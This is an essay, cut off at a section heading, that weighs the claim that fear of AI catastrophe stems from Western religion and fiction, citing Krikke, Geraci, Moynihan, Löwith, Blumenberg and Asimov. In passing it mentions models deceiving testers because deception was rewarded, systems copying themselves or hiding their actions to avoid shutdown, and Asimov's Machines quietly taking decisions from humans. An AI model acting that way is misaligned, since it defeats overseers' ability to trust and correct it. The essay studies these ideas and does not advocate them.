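# Is the Fear of AI Catastrophe a Western Cultural Construction?

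## What the claim says, and what would make it true

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI), and many who study it, warn that advanced systems could wipe out humanity or escape its control. Other writers reply that this fear is a product of Western culture. They trace it to biblical prophecies of the end of the world, to *Frankenstein* and a century of robot fiction, or to the outlook of Silicon Valley, and they point to other countries, above all Japan, where people seem not to share it. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, made this argument in a widely read 2018 essay on why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not.

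Jan Krikke, a former Japan correspondent, makes the whole case in an opinion article for Asia Times. He starts with two American films. In *WarGames* (1983), a supercomputer in charge of the US nuclear arsenal mistakes a teenager's simulation for a real war, and in *The Terminator* (1984), a defence system called Skynet "wakes up" and sets out to exterminate people. Krikke sees behind these films an older habit, dating from Descartes, of treating intelligence as an abstract property of an individual mind. He argues that people with this habit move too easily from intelligence to goals, from goals to agency and will, and from will to domination. People in Asia, he writes, usually regard the same technologies as tools. He concludes that the Western train of thought reflects "a particular metaphysical heritage more than it reflects technological reality".

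Arnaud Bertrand makes a milder version of the claim in *What's left for us after AI?* (2026), writing that much of the Western debate "springs from the same cultural soil". He argues that Europeans and Americans take intelligence to be what makes people human (they named the species *Homo sapiens*), so they see a more intelligent machine as a threat to their very being. Chinese thought, on his account, never made intelligence central in that way.

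### Existential risk and loss of control

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the general notion of existential risk into use in 2002, and he meant it to include disasters that leave survivors, such as a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow because tireless machines did its policing. A war that killed millions would not count if people rebuilt afterward.

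Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Lily Kuo's Straits Times article *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) gives the example of an AI so advanced that humans cannot stop it from launching a drone war or setting off a nuclear bomb. She also describes the response one might expect from Beijing, which is to pull the plug, black out the internet and arrest whoever was responsible. Much of the technical argument is about whether these measures would still work against a system that could copy itself elsewhere or hide what it was doing.

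Loss of control over AI and existential catastrophe from AI overlap, but either could happen without the other. People might lose control of a system that then does only modest damage, and a government or terrorist group might destroy humanity's future with an AI that obeyed every order. A critic who traces the fear of a machine revolt to *The Terminator* has therefore not yet explained the fear that people will misuse an obedient machine.

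### Three claims in one

Krikke's article contains three separate claims. The origin claim is that particular Western traditions produced the idea of AI catastrophe. The absence claim is that cultures without those traditions lack the idea, or at least the fear. The discrediting claim is that the idea is false or unsupported because of where it came from. Writers often treat the three as one, but a person can accept the origin claim or the absence claim and still think the danger is worth taking seriously.

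In *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (2025), Ammar Younas, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, treats existential threat as a preoccupation of Western philosophy of technology that draws on analogies with nuclear weapons, runaway evolution and the myth of Prometheus. He contrasts it with Confucian thought and with Indigenous American and African cosmologies, in which powerful non-human agents are bound by mutual obligations. Yet he grants that the Western concerns are "not without merit" and warns against dismissing legitimate risks.

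Remarks by Liang Fang, who heads AI safety and governance at the Beijing consultancy Concordia, support the absence claim. According to Hürriyet's *Yapay zeka kıyameti ne kadar olası?* ("How likely is the AI apocalypse?"), Liang said that in Chinese culture everything, including AI, comes from nature, so people see AI as a companion more than as an existential threat. Liang may or may not think extinction is likely, but someone who thought the cultural difference settled that question would have little reason to make a career of AI safety.

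### The idea and the thing

In *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), the Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking examined scholars' claims that things from emotions to quarks were social constructions. He asked in each case whether the scholars meant that society had constructed the thing itself or the idea of it. An idea can depend on historical accidents, so that people might never have formed it or might have formed it quite differently, even though the thing it refers to exists regardless. In one of his examples, doctors and campaigners developed the modern idea of child abuse from the 1960s onward, but adults had harmed children long before then.

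Tuberculosis is a simpler example. Many educated Europeans of the early nineteenth century thought of consumption, as they called it, as an affliction of sensitive and artistic people. Susan Sontag described this romantic view in *Illness as Metaphor* (1978), and it is hard to imagine outside the poetry and opera of the period. The bacterium that Robert Koch identified in 1882 had been killing people for thousands of years, including ancient Egyptians who had no such view of the disease. A historian can truthfully say that Romantic Europe constructed this idea of consumption, but it does not follow that the disease was harmless.

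Other ideas that grew out of a particular society turned out to be false. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a physician in the American South, announced a disease he named drapetomania, which supposedly made enslaved people run away. No such disease existed. Examining patients reveals the bacterium that separates Koch's disease from Cartwright's. Cartwright's motives do give a reason to distrust him. Philosophers call the attempt to turn that sort of suspicion into a refutation a debunking argument, and they disagree about how much such arguments can show.

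Hacking also noticed that people who call something a construction tend to go on to say that it is bad and that we would be better off without it. Krikke does this when he complains that fear of runaway machines draws attention away from labour rights and data governance, and that it lets a few corporations or states claim that only they can "contain" AI. These complaints are about the fear's effects, and they could all be fair even if the danger were real.

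Krikke also argues that no existing AI has permanently outgrown recoverable human oversight, and that models deceive their testers because deception scored well in training, not because they have a will of their own. This argument is about the machines, so its strength does not depend on Descartes's influence. Its weak point is that the definition of loss of control does not mention will. A system that deceives its testers because deception scores well may be as hard to stop as one that wants something. Krikke partly concedes this, since he thinks such behaviour merits investigation and asks for compulsory outside audits and legal liability.

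The comparison with disease fails in one respect. Hacking emphasized that people often change in response to the labels others put on them, whereas a bacterium does not change when doctors change their theory of it. Language models learn from human writing, including stories about rogue machines, so it is at least possible that the idea of AI catastrophe could help cause some of the behaviour it describes. In that case, its cultural origin would be part of the danger.

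### Which West?

Krikke moves from Hollywood to Descartes to "the West" within a few paragraphs. Kuo's report begins with a nightmare in Silicon Valley, and according to the caption above it, many in China find the warnings "remote and distinctly Western". These passages refer to at least three different groups of people, and evidence about one may show nothing about the others.

"Western" can mean heir to Latin Christianity, the Catholic and later Protestant churches of western Europe. This is the sense that matters if the fear descends from beliefs about the end of the world. The relevant evidence is religious texts, signs that writers on AI drew on them, and comparisons between countries. Poles, Italians and Mexicans inherit this tradition as fully as Californians do, so on this reading they should be about as frightened. Younas points out that Islamic end-times belief also has figures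 of immense power, the Mahdi and the Dajjal. He says believers understand them as part of a divinely guided moral journey, not as uncontrollable threats. If Muslims with strong beliefs about the last days turned out not to worry about AI, such beliefs could not be enough by themselves to produce the worry.

"Western" can also mean English-speaking. The evidence for that version of the claim is the language the arguments were written in, the reach of the films, and the order in which translations appeared. Researchers who read only English are badly placed to collect it. Frimpong (2024), in *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension*, reviewed 150 studies. He listed existential risk among the concerns of Western nations and reported that people in Japan see AI as an extension of human labour. He also acknowledged that he could search only in English, so he could easily have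 missed a fear that Japanese or Chinese authors discussed in their own languages.

Ideas that originate in English can spread beyond the English-speaking world. In AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, a researcher describes collecting more than 60 mainland Chinese media items about four Western essays on advanced AI. The researcher found that the summaries were mostly urgent in tone and treated the essays as credible, though they often avoided US–China rivalry and Communist Party control. This is diffusion, in which an idea spreads from one culture to another rather than arising independently in each. It fits well with the claim that the fear originated in the West, but poorly with the claim that it is absent elsewhere.

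Lastly, "Western" sometimes means Californian, referring to the few thousand founders, engineers and donors around San Francisco Bay who did much to make AI catastrophe a public subject. The evidence on this reading concerns money, friendships and commercial interest. Hürriyet, for example, mentions Chinese media reports that American AI firms engage in "fear marketing" to protect their position, an accusation unrelated to religious inheritance. Evidence for the Californian reading can also count against the Latin Christian one, as it would if engineers in San Francisco worried far more than engineers in Paris or Milan.

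### How often people give this reason

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first posted in 2025) gives a rough measure of how much the cultural argument figures in one public debate about AI risk. It covers episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists, technologists and others, released between 2018 and 2026. Two language models separately extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, and a third compared the results and made the final decision. Koçak and colleagues call a conclusion with its supporting premises a reasoning chain. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral.

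The researchers then grouped the chains by the mechanism each relied on. One optimistic mechanism is titled "Fiction and culture condition AI existential fear". According to this argument, a century of robot-takeover fiction, to which cultures were exposed differently, taught people to see a takeover as the natural next step. People also read human qualities into robots, so the fear is conditioned and not a rational assessment. This combines the origin claim with the discrediting claim. Two speakers made the argument, with one chain each, out of 101 optimistic chains (the sum of the study's counts). One further speaker compared talk of AI doom to a religion, and one attributed it to the status anxiety of clever men.

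Optimists far more often gave reasons about the technology. Ten chains rested on the claim that nobody can see a credible near-term path to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and eight on the claim that the real risk is human misuse. Yann LeCun, a well-known AI scientist and sceptic, argued that engineers will add safeguards step by step as systems improve, much as they refined the turbojet over decades. His argument does not depend on any view about Western culture. About two-thirds of the root disagreements between optimists and pessimists (those that did not depend on another disagreement) concerned causes or forecasts, and only about a ninth concerned values.

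The catalogue gives some support to Krikke's side. Four pessimistic chains, from four speakers, described a hostile uprising like those in the Skynet or Frankenstein stories, so such stories evidently play some part in some people's reasoning. More pessimists (14 chains from 12 speakers) relied on a different mechanism, in which a very capable system pursues goals that leave no place for humans.

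These counts deserve only modest weight because they come from a single English-language podcast whose guests lean toward science and technology. A historian of religion or an anthropologist of Japan would be more likely than a roboticist to raise the cultural argument. Two reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted chains without reservation, but the later grouping was less reliable. Only about three-quarters of the final mechanisms on existential risk had support from both models that did the initial sorting, and an entry that rests on two chains could easily have come out as one or four. More fundamentally, Koçak and colleagues recorded the reasons people state, and someone who thinks culture shapes the fear will answer that it does so without people stating it. That may be true, but it is a claim about causes and needs evidence from outside the debate.

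### What would count for and against

The most useful evidence for the origin claim would be documents showing that the people who first set out the risk arguments had read, quoted or grown up with the traditions in question, and that the idea reached other countries only after the books and films did. The claim that Western stories gave the idea its imagery is fairly harmless and easy to support, but the claim that nobody would have had the idea without them is much bolder. One author who independently arrived at the idea of runaway machines in China, Russia or the Islamic world would refute the bolder claim, and so would a Western author who reached it through mathematics or engineering without drawing on scripture or Gothic fiction.

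The absence claim needs evidence from people who know the idea and are not troubled by it, or from places where nobody has formulated it. The best test would be a survey that asked directly about extinction or loss of control, in the respondents' own language, in countries with different religious histories. Polls about whether AI is good or bad are a poor substitute, because someone can expect large benefits and still think there is a small chance of catastrophe. Asterisk cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents and fewer than 45 per cent of Americans saw AI as more beneficial than harmful. The magazine adds that among people who lived through China's mass layoffs of the 1990s, optimism and fear can look the same from outside.

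Official statements have a similar weakness. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), describes Beijing's more immediate nightmare as people using AI to tear society apart. This is better evidence of what the government stresses than of what Chinese engineers or novelists have imagined. A single clear counter-example is enough to refute the version of the absence claim in which other cultures lack the idea altogether. Bertrand may supply one himself. He cites Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who argues that making AI share human values "may very well be a suicidal mistake". Zhao's reasons differ from those usual in California, but someone who saw AI as only a tool would be unlikely to hold this view.

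Neither claim would establish the discrediting claim if true, and the danger could be imaginary even if both were false. People in imperial China and medieval Europe both took comets for omens of disaster, and their agreement did not make them right. To support the discrediting claim, a critic would have to show that the case for AI risk depends on a premise that only Western tradition makes plausible, such as that intelligence brings a will to dominate, and that the case fails without it. Even then, the critic would have shown that the belief lacks support, and it could still be true. A version of the argument that someone with no attachment to Western religion, fiction or philosophy of mind could follow and find plausible would count against the discrediting claim. So would behaviour in actual AI systems that points to the same danger whatever stories their makers grew up with.

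## The argument from Jewish and Christian end-times belief

Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, developed the most detailed version of the origin claim. In a 2008 journal article and a 2010 book, both titled *Apocalyptic AI*, he argued that popular books on robots and AI follow the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He uses "Apocalyptic AI" to mean the hopeful expectation that people will copy their minds into machines and live for ever. His subject was this hope rather than the fear of AI, though people who think that fear is religion in disguise will find plenty to quote in his work.

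An eschatology is a body of belief about the end of the world or of the present age. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) points out that an apocalypse, strictly speaking, is a text that reports a divine revelation, and that the word came to mean the catastrophe itself only in popular use.

### Three features and their machine counterparts

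Geraci's ancient evidence consists of 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch (Jewish works outside the Hebrew Bible), the letters of Paul, and the Book of Revelation. These texts were written while Greek and then Roman rulers governed Judea, and 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch respond to the Roman destruction of the Jerusalem temple in 70 CE. Geraci finds three features in these texts, and in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) he matches them to books by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). Kurzweil, an inventor, wrote *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

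The ancient writers felt alienated from the world. They believed that good and evil were at war and that evil was winning. "We hoped to be the head and have become the tail", the faithful complain in 1 Enoch. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the conflict is between mind and body. People learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades, and Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst part of dying.

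The ancient authors also expected God to replace this world with a perfect one. Isaiah had already spoken of new heavens and a new earth, but Geraci reads this as metaphor and the later versions in 1 Enoch and Revelation as literal. Moravec and Kurzweil expect machines to overtake human intelligence and open up a virtual world, from which thinking machinery will spread through the cosmos. Moravec calls this the "Mind Fire", and Kurzweil describes it as the universe waking up.

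Finally, people would need new bodies to live in the new world. Paul told the Corinthians that the dead would rise imperishable, and 2 Baruch says the righteous will become like angels. Moravec and Kurzweil think a person is a pattern in the brain, which a machine could copy and run indefinitely. Enough computing power might even bring back the dead as simulations.

The parallels go a little further than the three features. Exponential growth in computing takes the place of God's plan as the guarantee of the outcome. The timetable is similar too. In Revelation, Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before God destroys the old world and brings down the New Jerusalem. Moravec foresees a "comfortable tribalism" among helpful robots before biological life ends.

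This is a close match, and Kurzweil has called the work a "spiritual quest". But a resemblance does not show that one group of writers took anything from the other, and the wish to escape death is not confined to readers of Revelation. Taoist alchemists in China spent centuries trying to become immortals with refined bodies, and several Tang emperors probably died from their elixirs. Geraci concedes that nobody could have predicted mind uploading from a study of ancient Christianity, though he thinks the link is plain in hindsight. This calls for caution, because it is much easier to fit a pattern to a case one already knows. The third feature also fits less well than the other two. As Geraci notes, most ancient believers objected only to the bodies of sinful humanity and looked forward to better ones, whereas Moravec would be happy to do without flesh altogether.

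The vision also had little to do with daily work in robotics. Geraci surveyed robotics enthusiasts, mostly hobbyists, and 30 per cent had read at least one of the books in question. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims.

### What is left if everyone dies

In one forecast, a company builds a system far more capable than any human, the system's goals are incompatible with human survival, and everybody dies. Hardly anything in this forecast matches Geraci's three features. The forecaster is not alienated from the present world in the ancient sense, because she wants to save it, mortal bodies included. Nobody receives a purified body, and although a new world of a kind might follow, it would have no people in it.

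The hope and the fear can be very similar, as the case of Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, shows. Geraci lists him among the supporters of Moravec and Kurzweil. In 2000 Minsky also suggested that an AI told to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might turn the whole solar system, people included, into computing machinery for the task. Physically this is much the same event as Moravec's Mind Fire, except that human minds live on in the Mind Fire, while Minsky's AI uses people as raw material. A historian could fairly conclude that the two stories share a picture of the future. But Minsky's story lacks the rescue of the faithful, which is the part that Geraci traces to Jewish and Christian belief.

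Geraci makes the same distinction. In an extract from his 2022 book, which ThePrint published as *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, he calls apocalyptic believers "fundamentally optimistic". He says Hollywood's so-called apocalyptic films are only eschatological, since they show an end and no new beginning. By his definitions, then, a forecast of extinction with no new beginning is not Apocalyptic AI.

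Geraci's work still gives critics some support, because many people who fear the worst from AI also hope for a great deal from it. Two writers on his list, Kevin Warwick and Hugo de Garis, warned of machines ruling over people or of a terrible war over whether to build them. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot 2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, compares the fear of superintelligence to the coming of Gog and Magog, the enemies whose attack precedes the messianic redemption in Jewish tradition. The comparison fits some writing on existential risk fairly well. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity is passing through a uniquely dangerous period and could flourish for an immense span of time if it survives. Ancient apocalypses have the same sequence of danger followed by a golden age. But Ord thinks humanity could fail and that nothing would make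 up for it, which no ancient apocalyptic writer believed.

Syed Mustafa Ali, a computing lecturer at the Open University, accepts that apocalyptic ideas run through talk of AI but thinks Geraci left out race and colonialism (Ali, 2019). He connects existential risk with what he calls "White Crisis". If he is right, the "West" in the origin claim refers less to a religious inheritance than to a position of power that its holders fear losing. Comparing texts cannot settle this, but one could test it by checking whether worry about AI varies with race and status within Western countries.

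### Anxiety behind the hope and the fear

Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies how people talk about AI, argues that both the hope and the fear are rooted in anxiety, according to Geraci and Robinson's summary. She compared two groups. One was a conference of about 60 people at a British university on transhumanism, the movement to use technology to overcome ageing, death and other human limits. One speaker there urged the audience to work on "phasing out suffering" with technology. The other group was LessWrong, an online forum on rationality whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, works on making advanced AI safe.

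Her example from LessWrong was Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a member posted in 2010. He imagined a future AI that would do so much good that it would have reason to punish anyone who had known it was possible but hadn't helped build it, perhaps by tormenting a simulated copy of that person. Yudkowsky banned the topic and said it had done some readers "actual psychological damage". Other members thought it resembled the hell they had heard about at Sunday school.

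The Basilisk is much closer to the Christian pattern than a forecast of extinction is. It includes a judge, a reward for humanity at large and the resurrection of the dead for punishment, and it requires people to continue existing. Inherited religious ideas therefore seem to show most clearly in scenarios where somebody survives to be saved or damned. The forum's 2016 survey is consistent with such an inheritance, since 84 per cent of respondents held no religious views but only about 30 per cent came from families without religion.

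Singler's wider explanation is not especially Christian, however. She borrows from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who held that people everywhere treat dirt as "matter out of place", something that upsets their way of sorting the world. Singler suggests that AI is mind out of place, and that it disturbs us because we do not expect to find a mind there. If she is right, we should expect unease about AI in every culture, in forms that vary with where people expect to find minds. Her own cases are a student-run conference in Britain and an English-language forum, so they cannot show whether this is true.

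### Extinction as a modern idea

Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas, denies that the worry about extinction descends from prophecy at all. The publisher's description of his book *X-Risk* (2020) calls existential risk "far from being a secular reprise" of religious prophecy. In *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020), a shorter piece drawn from the book, he argues that the end of the world always has a moral in the old myths. God judges, or the gods live on, or creation begins again, so something of value lasts. Extinction has no moral and rewards nobody, and the universe carries on without us. On this view, a believer in the Last Judgment and a person worried about extinction have a basic disagreement about whether a good outcome is guaranteed.

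Moynihan thinks people could not have formed the modern idea until they gave up the old assumption that nature never permanently loses anything. Lucretius wrote of humankind perishing but expected that whatever was lost would eventually return. In the seventeenth century, many educated Europeans accepted that planets could die but supposed that humanlike beings lived on many others. The idea of irreversible loss took shape between about 1770 and 1800. The Baron d'Holbach, a French atheist, wrote that if the earth were destroyed, our species would be gone for good, and Georges Cuvier identified 23 extinct species from their fossils. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), a plague kills off humanity while the rest of nature survives.

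The break was not quite that clean, because at least for a while the new idea was still told in religious terms. Moynihan credits the first "last man" story to Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville, a former priest whose book came out in 1805, after his death. Adam appears in the plot, and the dead rise at the end.

Émile Torres, who has written a long history of the subject, *Human Extinction* (2024), gives religion a bigger part, but as an obstacle to the idea of extinction. In Salon's *We're all gonna die!* (2023), Torres distinguishes extinction in a weak sense, after which humans reappear, from extinction in the strong sense, which is permanent. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes believed in the weak kind. He had heard of marine fossils on dry land and concluded that floods repeatedly wiped out humanity and that it always came back. In Torres's account, Christianity then made even weak extinction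 nearly unthinkable, because it taught that each soul was immortal, so humanity was too, and that God's plan required people for the final reckoning.

According to Torres, this changed in the nineteenth century because educated Europeans began to lose their faith and because physicists in the 1850s worked out from the second law of thermodynamics that the sun would burn out and the earth would freeze. Extinction became an urgent worry only after 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands spread fallout around the globe. Fears about engineered germs and "ultra-intelligent" machines followed over the next few decades.

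Moynihan and Torres date the turning point at least half a century apart, and both rely mainly on European sources, so their generalizations about all earlier cultures are less well supported. But they agree that Christian doctrine worked against the idea of extinction, which reverses part of the origin claim. The idea may well be Western, because Europeans formed it while arguing about fossils, physics and God, but people came to it by giving up end-times belief. If so, devout believers in the Last Judgment should worry less than secular people about AI wiping everyone out, since they trust God not to allow it, whereas they should worry more if end-times belief feeds the fear.

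Günther Anders, a German-born philosopher who wrote about nuclear weapons, had already drawn this distinction. In *Apocalypse without Kingdom* (English translation, 2019), he asked readers to think about a "naked apocalypse", an end with no kingdom of God to follow. He believed hardly anybody had done so except the natural philosophers who speculated about the heat death of the universe. Even the revolutionaries of his century expected a classless society after the upheaval.

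Anders did compare people living under the threat of the bomb to the early Christians. He thought both lived in a limited span of time before an end that had not yet come, and both were scorned when they spoke of it. The feeling of living in the last days can therefore pass from one group to another while the reasons for it change completely. Critics are probably right that warnings about AI have a religious tone. But Anders, an unbeliever, called the early Christians' expectation of the end a fiction and thought the nuclear threat was the first literal threat of the end.

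### Progress as religion in disguise

German philosophers had a similar debate about the idea of progress during much of the 1950s and 1960s. They disagreed about what we can justifiably conclude when a modern belief resembles an old religious one. Robert Wallace explains both sides in the introduction to his English translation of the main reply, Blumenberg's *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1983).

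Karl Löwith opened the argument with *Meaning in History* (1949). He held that the Greeks and Romans saw history as a cycle in which cities and peoples grew, declined and gave way to others. Jews and Christians replaced the cycle with a single story that ran from creation to a final judgment. In his view, Condorcet, Hegel and Marx later kept this story but removed God when they described history as progress towards freedom or communism. Löwith called their faith in progress a secularization of eschatology.

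Hans Blumenberg replied in 1966 that this got the history wrong. In eschatology the end breaks into the world from outside, whereas progress comes from what people do within it. For most of their history, Christians had also feared the end times more than they hoped for them, and fear of judgment is an odd starting point for confidence in the future. Blumenberg thought the idea of progress grew out of experience in the seventeenth century, when astronomers and other investigators found that they could add to knowledge over generations, and writers and artists stopped treating the ancients as unsurpassable.

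Blumenberg explained the resemblance by arguing that Christianity had left behind questions, such as what history as a whole is for, that modern thinkers felt obliged to answer even after they had stopped believing the Christian answers. He called their replacement of the old answers with new ones reoccupation, and he thought it had led them to stretch the modest idea of progress far beyond what it could support.

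Löwith answered in 1968 that moving an otherworldly hope into this world is exactly what secularizing means. Torbidoni (2020) sides with Löwith in *Secularization, a valid category?*, arguing that Blumenberg treated secularization like the theft of church property and demanded proof that the same substance had been transferred. Löwith had claimed only that the expectation of a final fulfilment survived in a new setting.

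If Löwith is right, the habit of looking ahead to one decisive event that settles the meaning of history comes from Judaism and Christianity, and both Kurzweil and the people who fear AI may have it. But Löwith mainly criticized the belief that history is bound to turn out well. By that standard, Yann LeCun's confidence that engineers will add safeguards as they go is closer to secularized religion than the fear of extinction is. LeCun would no doubt say that his confidence comes from the history of the turbojet. His reasons should be answered on their own terms, and so should those of the people he disagrees with.

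I think most readers of the two literatures would find that Blumenberg's account fits the case better, because it allows AI risk to sound religious while its content comes from elsewhere. Asking how the human story ends is an old Christian habit. Heat death, the hydrogen bomb and runaway AI are new answers, and each rests on its own evidence. His account also gives a reason to be suspicious when someone offers a complete history of the future with a date attached, since the inherited question may have led them to claim more certainty than the evidence supports. A narrower claim, such as that people may be unable to correct a very capable system, avoids this problem because it doesn't try to say how history ends.

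### End-times belief outside the West

The origin claim also depends on end-times belief being distinctively Western, at least in the forms that matter. The Zoroastrians of ancient Iran are the hardest case for it. They taught that good and evil are mixed in the present world and that a saviour will come to separate them. The dead will rise, and everyone will wade through a river of molten metal that feels like warm milk to the righteous. Evil will then be powerless, and people will live for ever in perfect bodies on a renewed earth. This teaching has all three of Geraci's features. Some historians, including Mary Boyce and Norman Cohn, have argued that the pattern began in Iran and that Jewish writers took it from there during or after the centuries of Persian rule. Others doubt this because the fullest Zoroastrian accounts survive only in books from the ninth century CE or later.

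East Asian Buddhists have end-times beliefs too. According to a widespread teaching, the Buddha's message passes through an age of truth and an age of mere imitation into a final age of decline, which many Japanese believed had begun in 1052. An early Buddhist text describes human lifespans shrinking to ten years, until people mistake one another for wild animals and slaughter each other for seven days. A few hide in the forests and start again, lifespans gradually lengthen, and a future Buddha, Maitreya, appears. The text places his arrival in the very distant future, but rebels in China repeatedly announced that he was about to arrive or already had. One such group, the Red Turbans, rose against the Mongol dynasty in 1351, and one of their commanders later founded the Ming dynasty. Chinese Taoists of the early fifth century also circulated a scripture that foretold plague, war and flood,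 after which a messianic ruler would govern the chosen survivors.

So a violent and imminent end of the age, followed by a better one, was a familiar idea in China long before Western films like *The Terminator* could have introduced it. If Chinese people today worry less than Americans about AI, the lack of such a tradition cannot be the reason. A defender of the origin claim could answer that the tradition matters only if it is still alive. It plainly is in the United States, where the Pew Research Center found in 2022 that 39 per cent of adults believed humanity was living in the end times. In China, the Communist Party has suppressed religious movements of this sort. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the explanation partly political and concedes that Chinese culture has had such beliefs.

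Hindu tradition differs more from the Christian pattern. The world passes through four ages of increasing wickedness, and we live in the last, the Kali age. At its close Vishnu comes as Kalki, a warrior on a white horse, to destroy the wicked, and a golden age begins again. But by the usual reckoning the Kali age lasts 432,000 years, of which only about 5,000 have passed, and the cycle then repeats. Somebody who takes this literally has little reason to fear a final end this century. None of these traditions includes extinction in Torres's strong sense. They therefore count against the claim that the apocalyptic pattern is unique to Judaism and Christianity, but they don't show who first thought of a universe without people.

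India is therefore a useful place to test Geraci's thesis, and in 2010 he admitted that nobody knew how Indian religion might affect attitudes to robots. He has since done fieldwork among scientists and engineers in Bangalore, and has described staff honouring their laboratory equipment at Ayudha Puja, an annual festival for the tools of one's trade. *Futures of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the book from which ThePrint took its extract, compares India with the United States. Geraci traces American ideas about AI's future to biblical apocalypse and to the Cold War, when some Christians saw a world-ending conflict as a necessary step towards the Kingdom of God. He argues that AI researchers adopted that outlook and combined it with the technologies of science fiction.

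The comparison gives the origin claim only limited support. India has end-times beliefs, a large technology industry and millions of people who read English, so an Indian engineer who expects the Singularity, the moment when machine intelligence surpasses our own, may well have got the idea from Kurzweil. Such diffusion would fit Geraci's view that the vision is American. But India and the United States also differ in income, in the kind of work their technology companies do, and in how much control their engineers have over the most advanced systems. A person in Bangalore who rarely thinks about AI ending the world may be influenced by the Hindu ages, or may have less to do with the companies trying to build such AI.

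## The argument from Frankenstein, robots and slave revolt

Many critics trace the fear of AI to fiction rather than to religion. They argue that Westerners grow up on stories in which an artificial being turns on its maker, and so expect the same of real machines. "Pop culture has this huge power to shape peoples' thinking", says Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher known for her work on bias, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*. Krikke, in Asia Times, attributes much of the fear to the science fiction of the 1980s, but the plot is much older.

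### From Frankenstein to the robot

The argument usually starts with Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818). Victor Frankenstein, a student, builds a living creature from body parts and runs away in horror as soon as it opens its eyes. The creature learns to speak by spying on a family in a cottage, reads *Paradise Lost*, and tries to befriend the family, who drive him off. "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend", he tells Victor. He kills Victor's young brother and then demands a mate. Victor starts to make one but tears her to pieces, partly because the pair might have children who would endanger "the very existence of the species of man". The creature kills Victor's best friend and Victor's bride in revenge.

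*Frankenstein* raised the possibility of human extinction eight years before Shelley made it the subject of *The Last Man*, but only in passing. The creature says he will live in the wilds of South America if he gets his mate. He harms only one family and its friends, and Shelley gives Victor much of the blame for abandoning the creature.

The Czech writer Karel Čapek made human extinction the main plot of *R.U.R.* (1920), short for Rossum's Universal Robots. A factory on an island mass-produces artificial workers out of a substitute for living flesh. Čapek's brother Josef suggested calling them robots, from *robota*, the Czech word for forced labour. Helena Glory comes to the island to campaign for the robots' liberation, marries the general manager and persuades one of his scientists to make some robots more like people. Meanwhile governments arm robots to fight their wars, and women stop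 having babies. The robots organize and kill every human except Alquist, the company's builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. At the end two robots fall in love, and Alquist sends them off as a new Adam and Eve.

*R.U.R.* is good evidence for part of the origin claim. Its ending draws on Genesis, and Čapek himself compared his robots to the Golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend. But he wrote in Czech, in Prague, so the tradition behind the play cannot be the English-speaking one. The play reached New York in 1922, London in 1923 and Tokyo in 1924, so people outside the West have had almost as long as Western audiences to absorb its warning.

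Isaac Asimov, the American science fiction writer, was tired of this plot before he began publishing. He thought of robots as machines built with safeguards, like any others, and in 1942 he stated his Three Laws of Robotics. A robot may not harm a human or allow one to come to harm, it must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. In his story "Little Lost Robot" (1947), a character calls the fear of robots a "Frankenstein complex". The phrase makes the fear sound like a neurosis, and it is still a convenient way to dismiss worries about AI.

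Asimov named the Frankenstein complex, but his own stories are less reassuring than the phrase. In "Little Lost Robot", the authorities have weakened the first law in a few robots, and when an irritated physicist tells one of them to get lost, it obeys by hiding among 62 robots that look just like it. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the Machines that run the world's economy bear nobody any ill will, but they conclude that people would harm themselves if left in charge, and quietly take the important decisions out of human hands.

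*Between Fear and Desire, the "Monster" Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Tlili, 2025) bases a version of the argument on the literary scholar Jeffrey Jerome Cohen's claim that every monster expresses the anxieties and desires of the culture that invents it. Tlili argues that the fear of losing control reflects people's doubts about their own independence, and cites *I, Robot* and *Eagle Eye* as Western films in which the machines set out to drive humanity to extinction. But the computer in *I, Robot* (2004) seizes power to protect humanity from itself, much like the Machines in Asimov's 1950 book.

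Tlili also counts real properties of AI as monstrous traits, such as producing results its makers did not expect. That makes it hard to discredit the fear with this method, because Cohen devised it for creatures that do not exist, and it yields much the same reading of AI whether or not AI is dangerous. Tlili does not try to discredit the fear, and he asks for regulation.

### Masters who fear their slaves

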